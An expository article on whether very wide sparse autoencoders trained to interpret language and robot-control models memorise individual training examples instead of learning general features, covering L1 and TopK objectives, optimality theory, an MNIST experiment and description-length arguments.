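# Do very wide sparse autoencoders memorise dataset examples instead of learning general features?

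## What does a sparse autoencoder learn, and when has it memorised an example?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network with one hidden layer that researchers train to interpret a larger network, usually a language model. It rewrites the larger network's internal numbers as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry stands for something a person can recognise, such as Korean text or the moment when a robot's gripper closes. Dictionaries had about a hundred thousand entries in 2023 and have since grown to tens of millions. With that many entries, some could come to stand for single items in the training data, and a researcher could learn nothing from such an entry about how the network treats any other input.

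### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the activation. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, which makes the network harder to interpret by examining neurons one by one. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

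The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. If the network represents 5,000 features, their directions overlap, and reading one feature picks up traces of others.

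Features can share dimensions with little interference if they are rare. In the extreme case, two features share a single number, which is the strength of feature A minus the strength of feature B. A positive number then means A and a negative number means B. This fails only on inputs that contain both features, which become less common as the features become rarer. Shi and colleagues point out that a read-out which sets negative values to zero recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rare, while any linear read-out leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. They also note that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, when perpendicular feature directions happen not to line up with the neurons. In both cases, the remedy is to look for directions rather than interpret individual neurons.

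Bricken and colleagues therefore write an activation as a constant vector plus a sum of feature directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present. Nobody knows the directions in advance, and because there are more of them than the activation has dimensions, infinitely many sums give the same activation. An SAE narrows the choice by favouring sums with few terms.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

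The first half of an SAE, the encoder, turns an activation x into a list of strengths:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

It multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias to each result and sets every negative value to zero, which is all that ReLU means. Each position in z is a latent, and a latent is active on an input when its value is above zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation:

x′ = Wz + b

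Each column of W is one latent's direction, so x′ is a constant b plus the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by that latent's strength. The width of the dictionary is the number of latents. An ordinary autoencoder has to compress because its hidden layer is narrower than its input. An SAE usually has a hidden layer much wider than its input and is constrained by allowing only a few latents to be active at once.

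Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make this loss small:

‖x − x′‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared error increases as reconstruction gets worse. The L1 penalty is the sum of the active latents' strengths, multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researcher picks, so the total loss is lower when a latent that barely improves the reconstruction stays at zero. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so Bricken and colleagues fixed every direction at length one. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. The loss does not depend on what a latent means, on new data, or on what the network does next with the activation. Bricken and colleagues see the last omission as an advantage, because a latent's effect on the network's output can then serve as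 an independent check.

The L1 penalty also pulls all strengths towards zero, including those that ought to be large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced it with TopK, a rule that keeps the k largest values in z and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the squared error alone, and k fixes the L0, the average number of latents active on one input. But TopK uses the same number of latents on every token, however little information the activation contains. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the n × k largest values across a batch of n activations. The average stays at k, but the number of latents active on a single input ranges from one, typically on the marker that opens a text, to more than 80. With an average of 32 active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed activations from the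 language models GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B more accurately than TopK did.

An SAE's width can overstate how many latents it actually uses, because some stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their latents died. They then initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. With both changes, only 7% of latents died in a dictionary of 16 million. Bricken and colleagues had earlier used a cruder method, resetting the encoder weights of dead latents to match training examples that the SAE was reconstructing badly. This matters for memorisation because a latent revived this way begins as a detector for one example, and whether it becomes broader depends on the training that follows.

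### Three things that "memorised" can mean

Researchers usually interpret a latent by listing the inputs that activate it most strongly. If the list is twenty copies of one sentence from a software licence, at least three different situations could have produced it.

The latent may be a datapoint feature. In that case, its direction is essentially the activation the network computed for that sentence, and it fires only on that sentence and its duplicates. In a dictionary for images of handwritten digits, the equivalent is a latent that depicts one whole digit.

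The latent may instead stand for a narrow pattern, such as a particular legal word after a semicolon, for which the licence happens to be the strongest example in the sample. New documents will contain the pattern too. The clearest examples are latents for a single word. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched for these among 3.9 million latents from six language models. Their main test used the twenty tokens on which a latent was strongest. One complete word had to account for at least 60% of those tokens, and the top value had to exceed the next by at least 30% of its own size. In GPT-2 Small, 364 latents passed. Such a latent is as specific as a latent can reasonably be, but it still generalises well, because the word appears in texts that the SAE never processed.

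In the remaining situation, the language model did the memorising. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) uses the standard definition, under which a model has memorised a training text if, given the opening tokens and always picking the most likely next token, it reproduces the rest exactly. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) traced such recitation to particular subnetworks. The subnetworks that start a recitation can also continue it, but some others can only continue it. Recitation is therefore something the network does, so a latent that is active during it describes the network correctly, however narrow the latent looks.

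Only the datapoint feature is a failure of the dictionary to generalise. It is uncertain how often a latent for a recited text occurs, but there are reasons to expect few latents that each match a single text. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* describes memorised information as residing in a set of distributed and abstract states, which is hard to reconcile with one direction per text. The dictionary may also fail to capture some of this information. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* compared detectors that predict whether a document was in the fine-tuning data of Pythia, a family of open language models. The detectors did worse on SAE reconstructions, and much of the missing evidence was in the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct.

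### Which measurements tell them apart

| What the latent is | Distinct contexts, duplicates removed | Firing on held-out data | The network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datapoint feature | One | Only on copies of the example | The network does not recite the example |
| Latent for a narrow pattern | Many | Wherever the pattern recurs | Deleting the latent weakens the prediction that goes with the pattern |
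| Latent for a recited text | One | Wherever a new document quotes the text | The network recites the text, and deleting the latent disrupts the recitation |

Firing frequency is not in the table because it is low in every row. It is the simplest statistic to compute, but also the easiest to misread. If training goes through the data once, a latent that fires on a single passage will be silent for the next 10 million tokens and so count as dead under the rule of Gao and colleagues. A latent for a rare but real pattern can also count as dead. Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), who trained SAEs on robot-control models in *Beyond Task Success*, call a latent dead only if it never activates on any recorded episode (one attempt at a task). For the other latents, they compute coverage, the fraction of episodes in which the latent fires, and warn against reading it without other statistics. However, their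 label "memorized" includes latents for particular objects as well as latents for particular episodes, and an object can appear again in a new episode.

Counting distinct contexts is more informative, provided duplicates are removed first, so that a hundred copies of a licence count as one context. Testing a latent on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that the SAE did not train on, is the most direct way to see whether it generalises, but the sample has to be large. If a pattern occurs on average once in 10 million tokens, a sample of 1 million tokens will miss it about nine times in ten, and a sample needs about 30 million tokens to have a 95% chance of including it. Writing new sentences that contain the suspected pattern is quicker, and Bricken and colleagues accept such synthetic examples as tests of an interpretation. Cho and colleagues ran a similar check on 2,872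 latents from dictionaries for a Llama model. They had matched each latent to a word using only its direction, without looking at any text, and every latent fired on its word at least once in 4,096 evaluation sequences.

On held-out data, a datapoint feature and a latent for a recited text both fire on copies and quotations. They can be told apart by testing whether the language model itself recites the text, which doesn't require an SAE. Because a model can also continue some texts exactly by guessing, Zhang and colleagues compare it with a reference model that has had less exposure to the text. In their example, both models give a high probability to "is" after "Alice's phone number", but only the model that has learned the particular number gives a high probability to its digits.

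Deleting the latent and measuring the change in output adds evidence, but both strong and weak effects can be ambiguous. A datapoint feature may carry most of the activation on its own example, so deleting it can change the output there even if the network has memorised nothing. A weak effect can occur because other parts of the activation make up for the loss. Cho and colleagues found that deleting a single-word latent lowered the network's score for that word in 178 of the 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer they tried. But in one family of dictionaries, this compensation brought the word back to within twice its earlier rank 96 to 98% of the time. Interventions also need a well-chosen target. In *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) reduced a Gemma model's recall of the opening lines of famous books by adding the directions of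 SAE latents to its activations. They picked the latents at random, so the result shows that changing the activations can disturb recall, but it is not evidence that any latent stores a book.

Robot-control models show how hard it can be to separate general latents from memorised ones. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, studied models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They labelled 30 latents per dataset by hand as general or memorised, fitted a separate classifier for each dataset using coverage and three other firing statistics, and applied the classifiers to thousands more latents. The classifiers labelled 97% of latents as memorised for a model fine-tuned on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and 89% for one fine-tuned on DROID, a more varied collection of real recordings.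 Using separate classifiers weakens the comparison between these figures somewhat.

Swann and colleagues attribute the memorising to the robot model. They have some evidence for this, since similar models fail when the scene changes slightly, and strengthening a memorised latent sometimes made the robot replay what looked like a stored movement. But the SAEs could also have contributed. With 2,048 latents for an activation of 2,048 numbers, they are narrow compared with SAEs trained on language models, yet the LIBERO activations came from only 1,693 episodes, so there was more than one latent per episode. Firing statistics from the training episodes cannot show how much of the memorising is due to the robot model and how much to the SAE.

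### Too few latents and too many

A narrow dictionary is less likely to memorise examples, but it may have too few latents for the many features a language model represents. It must then either leave features out or use one latent for several, which brings back the mixtures that made neurons hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need more latents to reach the same reconstruction quality.

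Adding latents to an SAE does not necessarily make it learn features that were missing. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) illustrates this with data that lie on a circle. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents divide the circle into ever shorter arcs, with one latent per arc. Each refinement lowers the loss slightly, possibly at the expense of rarer features elsewhere. Something similar, known as feature splitting, happens in real dictionaries when several narrow latents replace a broad one. An SAE can also learn a combination of features instead of the separate features. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), if red things are often triangles, an SAE can use one fewer active latent by learning "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle". A dictionary that did this for every common combination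 of colour and shape would reconstruct its data well but have no latent for triangles in general.

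## Why does the training objective favour one latent per example?

An SAE can lower its loss by giving a combination of three, ten or fifty features its own latent, just as it can with "red triangle". A combination of fifty features may occur in only one passage of the training data. If the dictionary is wide enough, the lowest loss comes from giving each training example its own latent. This is a theorem for an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty. Real SAEs differ in ways that weaken the result but don't remove it.

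### A saving and its price

Suppose activations consist of two numbers, the constant b is zero, and the training data are the points (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The obvious dictionary has one latent along each axis, so (1,1) contains both features. A wider dictionary adds a latent along the diagonal. Like the others, it has length one, so it needs a strength of √2 (about 1.41) to rebuild (1,1).

| Training point | Strengths with two latents | L1 cost | Strengths with three latents | L1 cost |
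|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Total | | 4 | | 3.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly, but the wider one has a lower L1 penalty and a lower L0 (1 instead of 1.33).

The drawback of the wider dictionary appears on a new point such as (2,1). The two axis latents rebuild it exactly, with strengths 2 and 1. If only one latent may be active, as for every training point in the wider dictionary, the best choice is the diagonal latent, which gives (1.5, 1.5) and a squared error of 0.5. If two may be active, the wider dictionary can rebuild (2,1) exactly, but the training objective favours doing so by adding the first axis latent to the diagonal one. A researcher would then read the new input as one feature plus a copy of an old example.

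This small dictionary still contains both axis latents because each feature occurs alone in some training example. If every example contained several features, a dictionary with one latent per example might have no latent for any single feature.

By the triangle inequality, when two latents with different directions are active on a point, the sum of their strengths is greater than the length of the vector they add up to. One latent along that vector therefore gives the same reconstruction with a lower L1 penalty. The reduction grows with the number of features. If an activation contains m perpendicular features of equal strength, the penalty is m times that strength with separate latents and √m times with a single latent. Using a single latent thus halves the penalty for four features and reduces it by 90% for a hundred.

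### Why sharing a latent is no cheaper

The result is older than SAEs for language models. In *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations*, Bach, Mairal and Ponce (2008) studied how to write data points as combinations of dictionary entries when the dictionary can grow without limit. With an L1 penalty on the coefficients, one optimal dictionary is a copy of the data, and each point uses only its own entry. Bach and colleagues describe such solutions as trivial.

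The L1 penalty allows one latent per example because it sums activation strengths regardless of which latents they belong to. The penalty is 100 whether one latent is active at strength 1 on a hundred points or a hundred latents are each active at strength 1 on one point. Sharing a latent therefore doesn't reduce the penalty, and by the triangle inequality, a private latent gives a lower penalty whenever the shared one has to be combined with others to reconstruct a point.

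Bach and colleagues compared this with an L2 penalty, which takes the square root of the summed squares of each entry's coefficients. That penalty is 10 for the shared latent and still 100 in total for the hundred private ones. The resulting dictionaries are small, but most entries are active on most points, so the codes are not sparse. The L1 penalty keeps the number of active latents low on each input but does not penalise the total number of latents. In an SAE trained with it, examples have to share latents mainly because the researcher has fixed the width.

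### Points on the same ray share a latent

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) applied this result to the L1 loss that SAEs use, including the bias term b. In a wide enough dictionary, one latent per data point is again a global optimum, meaning no other solution has a lower loss. But the optimum may need fewer latents than there are data points.

A latent's direction starts at the bias. Two points on the same ray from the bias differ only in their distance from it, so one latent can reconstruct both, at different strengths, with no higher loss than two latents would give. The optimum therefore needs one latent per distinct ray. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four became active, one for each arm. If each example is a single number, there are at most two rays, so two latents are enough for any number of examples.

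The position of the bias determines which points share a ray. If every point has a latent aimed at it, the strength needed to reconstruct a point exactly is its distance from the bias. The total L1 penalty is then proportional to the sum of these distances, and the position that minimises this sum is, by definition, the geometric median. (The mean minimises the sum of squared distances.) This is why Dorrell finds that the optimal bias approaches the geometric median as the penalty's weight goes to zero.

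The three-point example is much weaker if the bias is free to move. Placing the bias at the geometric median of the three points, about (0.79, 0.79), lowers the three-latent dictionary's sparsity penalty from 3.41 to 1.93. Two latents also do better, because with the bias at (1,1) they only have to reconstruct the other two points, for a total penalty of 2. Adding the third latent still lowers the penalty, but by 0.07 instead of 0.59.

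Activations in a language model have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so two of them will rarely lie on exactly the same ray unless they come from duplicated text. The number of rays is therefore close to the number of distinct activations. But many activations may lie on nearly the same ray, and giving each its own latent then reduces the sparsity penalty only slightly. In the circle example from *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, this reduction shrinks quickly as latents are added. A point halfway between two neighbouring latents has to use both. With 4 evenly spaced latents, reconstructing that point exactly incurs a penalty 41% higher than if it had its own latent. The excess falls to 8% with 8 latents and to under 1% with 24.

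### When another latent stops helping

These results for exact reconstruction assume a vanishing penalty. At a realistic penalty, the best strengths are slightly too small, because removing the last of the error would increase the penalty by more than it reduces the error. Dorrell writes the coefficient of the L1 penalty as 2λ, so the optimal strength of a latent aimed straight at a point is λ less than the point's distance from the bias. Points closer to the bias than λ get no latent.

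The convention also gives a simple stopping test. Each training point has a residual, the part of its activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. If small adjustments cannot improve a solution and no residual is longer than λ, then no additional latent can lower the loss, and the solution is a global optimum. This is because giving one point a new latent along its residual, at a tiny strength ε, reduces the squared error by about 2ε times the residual's length but raises the penalty by 2λε. The new latent therefore lowers the loss only if the residual is longer than λ.

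In the three-point example with zero bias and two latents, each active latent's strength falls short by λ. The residuals of (1,0) and (0,1) have length λ, so both points pass the test. The residual of (1,1) is (λ, λ), with length 1.41λ, so the test fails only at (1,1), which is also the only point where adding a private latent lowers the training loss.

Dorrell's measurements on a public SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on GPT-2 Small, give a rough estimate of how far a real dictionary is from passing this test. The SAE's λ is about 3% of an activation's distance from the mean. It leaves 14% of the variance unexplained, so a typical residual is about 37% of that distance. The residuals are therefore around twelve times too long, and giving almost any token its own latent would still lower the idealised loss. The theory also predicts that, at an optimum, the component of the residual along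 an active latent's direction equals λ. The SAE comes close to this, since the median of this component across latents was 2.38 and the median λ was 2.32.

Training may fail to find a global optimum even if one exists. Dorrell addresses this by considering a much larger width. For N data points, let Q be an N × N table that records, for each pair of points, how strongly they use the same latents. If the directions are always the best ones for the current strengths, the loss depends on the strengths only through Q, and it is convex in Q, so it has no local minimum worse than the global one. Only a limited width can stop the whole problem from being convex, because a narrow dictionary cannot produce every possible Q. Q is symmetric, so it has N(N+1)/2 independent entries, and that many latents are enough to produce any Q that non-negative strengths can produce. The whole problem is therefore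 convex at this width.

So N latents are enough for a best solution to exist, and N(N+1)/2 are enough to rule out worse local minima in Q. For three points, these widths are 3 and 6. For the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used, they are 8 billion and about 3 × 10¹⁹. Dorrell calls the larger width unrealistic but uses it in proofs. If a narrow solution passes the stopping test, padding it with dead latents up to that width shows that it is globally optimal. Bach and colleagues warn that, in their version of the problem, a method that adjusts coefficients and directions separately, as SAE training does, may get stuck even at that width.

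### What a ReLU encoder can isolate

So far, we have assumed that each training point could have whatever strengths made the loss lowest. A real SAE can only use strengths that its encoder can compute. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes a ReLU latent as active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. A latent can therefore be active for only one example if a flat boundary separates that example from all the others.

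Readers discussed this difficulty under a blog post by Till (2024), *Do Sparse Autoencoders Find "True Features"?*, which argues that the L1 penalty leads SAEs to learn common combinations of features. One commenter wrote that infinite width and infinite training data would give perfect reconstruction and perfect sparsity, and called this maximal feature splitting. Someone replied that, unless all inputs had equal magnitude, an SAE with one hidden layer could not stop latents from firing on nearby inputs, so many latents would be active at once and the sparsity would be lost.

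The objection is right for some data. A flat boundary can separate one point from the others only if that point is not a weighted average of them. The three points in the example meet this condition, and another comment under Till's post gives an encoder that isolates each of them. For an activation (x, y), its latents compute y − x, x + y − 1 and x − y before the ReLU, and exactly one is positive on each training point. Adding the training point (0.8, 0.6) breaks the condition, because that point is an average of (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) with weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Any latent's value on the new point before the ReLU is therefore the same weighted average of its values on the other three, so a latent that is active on the new point must also be active on at least one of them. This means no ReLU encoder can give the new point a private latent, as the ideal solution does.

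With the encoder from the comments, memorising does more harm than the idealised argument suggests. Multiplying the middle latent's output by √2 makes it rebuild (1,1) correctly. On the new point (2,1), however, two latents fire and together give (3,2), a squared error of 2. The axis latents rebuild the point exactly with the simplest possible encoder, which reads off x and y. The memorising dictionary contains directions that could rebuild (2,1), but its encoder learned strengths that are right only on the training points.

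The exception for equal magnitudes matters in practice because Gao and colleagues scale every activation to length one before it enters the SAE. Points on a sphere are never averages of one another, so a flat boundary can always separate one from the rest, and the objection fails in their setting. Isolation may still be hard to learn. If an example's nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to it, a ReLU latent aimed at the example needs encoder weights of length 100 to go from zero on the neighbour to full strength on the example. For activations of varying length, the high dimension probably also makes single examples easier to isolate, since a far larger share of a cloud's points can lie at its edge in 500 dimensions than in two.

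Other theoretical work finds a more general gap between ideal codes and those an encoder can compute. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill and Klindt (2024) consider activations made from more sparse sources than they have dimensions, with at most K sources active at once. They prove that an encoder with a single linear step and a nonlinearity cannot always recover the right sources, even when the activation contains enough information to do so. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that the usual encoder is too simple to learn the standard solutions of sparse coding, an older method that searches for the best strengths separately for each input.

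These results do not show that SAEs are safe from memorising. The theorem by O'Neill and Klindt assumes that K is at least 2, so it does not cover a dictionary with one latent per example, where only one latent is active at a time. The difficulty it proves applies to codes that combine several features, which a general dictionary needs. A weak encoder could therefore make general latents harder to use as well as private latents harder to isolate, and the theory does not settle which effect is larger. Replacing the encoder with a search for the best strengths, one of the alternatives that O'Neill and Klindt tested, would remove both difficulties and make the idealised result apply more directly.

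### What changes under TopK

TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, so the triangle-inequality argument does not apply to them. Reconstructing a point with a smaller sum of strengths does not lower their loss. In the three-point example with k = 2, the two axis latents already give zero loss, so adding a diagonal latent cannot lower it. With k = 1, any two latents leave a total squared error of at least 0.38, while three can reduce it to zero. TopK favours combined latents only when k is smaller than the number of features present in an activation.

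In language models, k is probably too small, because the reconstructions are never exact. A latent that covers two features frees one of the k slots for active latents, which the SAE can use to reduce the remaining error. With BatchTopK, a slot saved on one input can be used for any other input in the batch.

When k is large enough for exact reconstruction, the TopK loss often does not determine the dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that all lie on one line through the origin. Infinitely many TopK SAEs with k of at least 2 reconstruct such data perfectly, and two of them can have active directions that are almost perpendicular to each other. The proof uses pairs of latents that lean away from the line at equal angles on opposite sides, so that their sideways components cancel. An L1 penalty would discourage such pairs, because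 two latents that each lean by 60 degrees need twice the total activation of a single latent along the line. L1 therefore favours the most direct reconstruction, which in a wide dictionary uses a latent private to one example. The TopK loss is equally low for any exact reconstruction that uses at most k latents, including one built from general latents.

TopK makes private latents easier to compute. A latent is active if its pre-activation is among the k largest, so it doesn't have to clear a fixed threshold. Hindupur and colleagues show that this rule separates inputs by angle. Suppose that all activations have length one, k is 1, and each training activation serves as both the encoder weights and the direction of one latent. Each training activation then activates its own latent most strongly, with a value of 1, and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly without large weights. This SAE works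 as a lookup table that returns the stored training activation nearest to the input.

Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent can reconstruct perfectly by filling the space densely with latents, while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting". With their initialisation, an infinitely wide TopK SAE is optimal before training starts. They add that this effect appears too slowly as width increases to matter at realistic scales.

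In their limit, the dictionary fills the whole space and has a latent near every possible activation, so it reconstructs new data as well as old, but its latents still don't represent any pattern that inputs share. Dorrell's solution, by contrast, has one latent for each of N training points and can fail on a new point. Low reconstruction error on held-out data therefore rules out a dictionary that has only stored its training set, but it doesn't show that the latents are general.

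Existing SAEs are far too small to cover the space of activations. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for how reconstruction error on GPT-4 activations depends on the SAE's width and on k, the number of latents active at once. For k = 32, the formula predicts that about 20% of the variance will stay unexplained however wide the SAE becomes. In theory the error should eventually reach zero, so the formula cannot hold for unlimited width. One possible explanation they give is that activations contain unstructured noise, and adding latents reduces the error from this noise extremely slowly. At the widths trained so far, an SAE may gain much more from finding shared structure than from storing examples.

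An SAE with one active latent per input and far fewer latents than examples sorts its data into clusters. Each latent represents what the members of a cluster have in common, so a single active latent is not in itself a sign of memorising. O'Neill and Klindt cite earlier work on image networks in which K-means, a standard clustering method, scored higher than SAEs on measures of interpretability. Memorising becomes a risk when few latents are active and the SAE's width approaches the number of distinct examples.

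### Is too much splitting better than too little?

The commenter who described the infinite-width limit argues that optimising reconstruction and sparsity gives reasonable results at practical scales, even though they are not what researchers fundamentally want, and did not conclude that researchers should abandon SAEs. The commenter also notes that maximal splitting needs exponentially many latents. Twenty features that can each be present or absent already form more than a million combinations.

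The commenter preferred too much splitting to too little. A latent that mixes unrelated features is hard to interpret. If the dictionary splits a feature into smaller pieces, researchers can still do circuit finding, tracing how the network computes its output from one latent to the next. The person who replied mostly agreed but raised two problems. Someone has to work out which features each combined latent contains, and the dictionary may use so many latents for common combinations that it never represents rarer features.

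Splitting a feature into narrower latents is reasonable as long as those latents together still detect the feature on new inputs. Till discusses dictionaries from Bricken and colleagues in which one latent responds to "the" in mathematical prose and another to "the" in physics writing. Grouping enough of these latents gives a detector for "the" that works on documents the SAE has never processed. But if each latent fires on only one training sentence containing "the", grouping a thousand of them gives a detector for only those thousand sentences.

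## What did the handwritten-digit experiment find, and can description length choose the width?

An idealised SAE does best with one latent per training example, but real training might never reach that solution. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) appears to be the first paper to show something like it in trained SAEs, in an experiment on handwritten digits. The paper also proposes avoiding such dictionaries by choosing the SAE with the shortest description length, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the activations using that SAE.

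### Fragments, strokes and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs directly on images from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of single handwritten digits. They varied the width and L0, and compared SAEs with the same mean squared error on test images, 0.0150. Each image is a list of 784 pixel values, so researchers can view each latent's direction as an image too and see what the latent has learned.

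Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small pieces of digits or, at the extreme, diffuse patterns that cover most of the image. Wide SAEs with few active latents learned pictures close to whole digits, similar to images in the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description length was between these two types. Its latents looked like longer pen strokes that could each be part of several digits.

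Ayonrinde and colleagues describe the whole-digit latents as memorised, but part of their evidence is only visual. They show a random sample of latents from each SAE, taken at several levels of firing frequency, and do not match any latent to a particular training image. A latent that looks like a complete 7 could be a copy of one 7 or an average of fifty similar ones. The blog version of *Interpretability as Compression* adds stronger evidence, explaining that the whole-digit latents look noisy because the wide SAEs had begun to overfit and their training had to stop early. An SAE overfits when it keeps improving on its training images while getting worse on new ones, so these SAEs were learning details specific to the training images, though the overfitting does not show which latents held those details.

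The wide SAEs also met the same test error as the others, so their latents could be combined to reconstruct new digits. A new 7 looks enough like stored 7s for a few of them to approximate it. But these SAEs no longer broke digits down into reusable parts, which is the reason for training an SAE.

The experiment made memorising easy in several ways. Training typically lasted for more than 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, so a latent aimed at one image could be adjusted to fit it more than 1,000 times. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) trained SAEs on 300 million tokens of web text, from a collection large enough that no passage needed to be repeated. Those SAEs had about 25,000 latents, or one for every 12,000 tokens, whereas 60,000 latents are enough to give every MNIST training image its own. Digits are also much less varied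 than text. They are all centred and similar in size, so one stored digit can stand in for many new ones. The result shows that training can move towards whole-example latents under these conditions, but language-model SAEs are trained under very different ones.

### Counting the bits

To define description length, Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine sending activations to a friend who has the SAE's decoder. For each activation, the sender names the active latents and gives their strengths, and the friend adds up the corresponding directions. If the dictionary has D latents, naming one takes log₂ D bits. If a strength takes B bits, the cost per activation is at most

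L0 × (B + log₂ D)

A wider dictionary usually lets fewer latents be active per input (a lower L0), but identifying each active latent takes more bits. When many latents are active, most of the description length comes from sending their strengths. When few latents are active in a very wide dictionary, the extra bits needed to identify them outnumber the bits saved by the lower L0. On MNIST, the description length was lowest between these two extremes.

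The formula gives only an upper bound, because a good code uses shorter names for common latents. Ayonrinde and colleagues used a more exact method for the MNIST comparison. They rounded the strengths as coarsely as they could without noticeably harming the reconstruction, which left about 5 bits per active latent and changed the error by about 0.0001. They then counted how often each latent took each rounded value, including zero, and computed the entropy of those frequencies, which is the average number of bits an ideal code needs per value. The description length is the sum of these entropies over all latents. A latent that is only on or off needs at most one bit per input, and far less if it is rarely on.

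This measure penalises width only slightly, because doubling the dictionary adds one bit to the index of each active latent. If describing an active latent takes 22 bits in total, doubling the width shortens the description whenever it lowers L0 by more than about 4%.

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrated the formula with Bloom's SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. About 65 of its 25,000 latents are active on a token, and they allow 7 bits per strength. The cost is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the raw activation at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. (Strengths are never negative, which is why 7 bits are enough for them. Raw activations also need a sign, so a fairer figure is 6,144.)

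They acknowledge that the comparison favours the SAE, because it reproduces only 93% of the variance. The error that accounts for the other 7% is a set of numbers about a quarter the size of the originals. If the reduction in size is spread evenly over the 768 numbers, sending the error takes about 1.9 fewer bits per number than sending the raw activation to the same precision. This saves about 1,470 bits in total, only slightly more than the 1,405 bits the SAE's code takes. The SAE is therefore a short description only for someone who doesn't need the last 7% of the variance.

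The third case in their comparison is a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257¹²⁸ sequences, and identifying one takes 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the description length as 13,993 bits per token. A reader of the blog version could not reproduce this number and was told that it was 1,999 multiplied by the 7 bits used for a latent's strength. But the formula adds those two numbers when one latent is active, which gives 2,006. With this correction, the SAE still has the shorter description, but the dictionary of all sequences needs only 1.4 times as many bits as the SAE instead of ten times.

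### The cost of the dictionary

No SAE could have a latent for each of the roughly 10⁶⁰² possible sequences, but one that memorised its training data would need only one latent per training activation. For Bloom's 300 million tokens, identifying a latent takes 28 bits and recording its strength takes 7, so the formula gives 35 bits per token. The real SAE needs 1,405, about forty times as many, so the formula by itself strongly favours memorising.

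The formula leaves out the bits needed to send the decoder. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives the standard definition of a two-part code, in which the total length is the number of bits needed for the model plus the number needed for the data once the receiver has the model. Ayonrinde and colleagues start from a code of this kind but drop the decoder's bits, reasoning that the sender transmits the decoder only once, so its share of the total becomes negligible as the amount of data grows. This is true if the width stays fixed. But if every new example adds a latent, the decoder grows as fast as the data, and the number of decoder bits per token never shrinks.

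At 7 bits per number, one GPT-2 direction costs 5,376 bits. Spreading the cost of all directions over the 300 million training tokens gives these totals:

| Method | Bits for the code, per token | Bits for the dictionary, per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 5,376 | 0 | 5,376 |
| SAE with 25,000 latents | 1,405 | 0.4 | about 1,405 |
| One latent per training token | 35 | 5,376 | 5,411 |

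Leaving out the dictionary barely changes the ordinary SAE's description length, but it removes nearly all of the memorising SAE's. With the dictionary included, the memorising SAE takes slightly more bits than sending the raw activations.

The same figures give the number of times a latent must be active to save as many bits as its direction takes to store. A latent that replaces two others saves about 22 bits each time, so it must be active about 250 times. A latent that reconstructs a whole activation by itself replaces 65 others and saves about 1,380 bits each time, so it only needs to be active four times. Even with the dictionary included, memorising a passage therefore shortens the total description if the passage occurs at least four times with the same text before it. Software licences and other standard notices can easily meet that condition.

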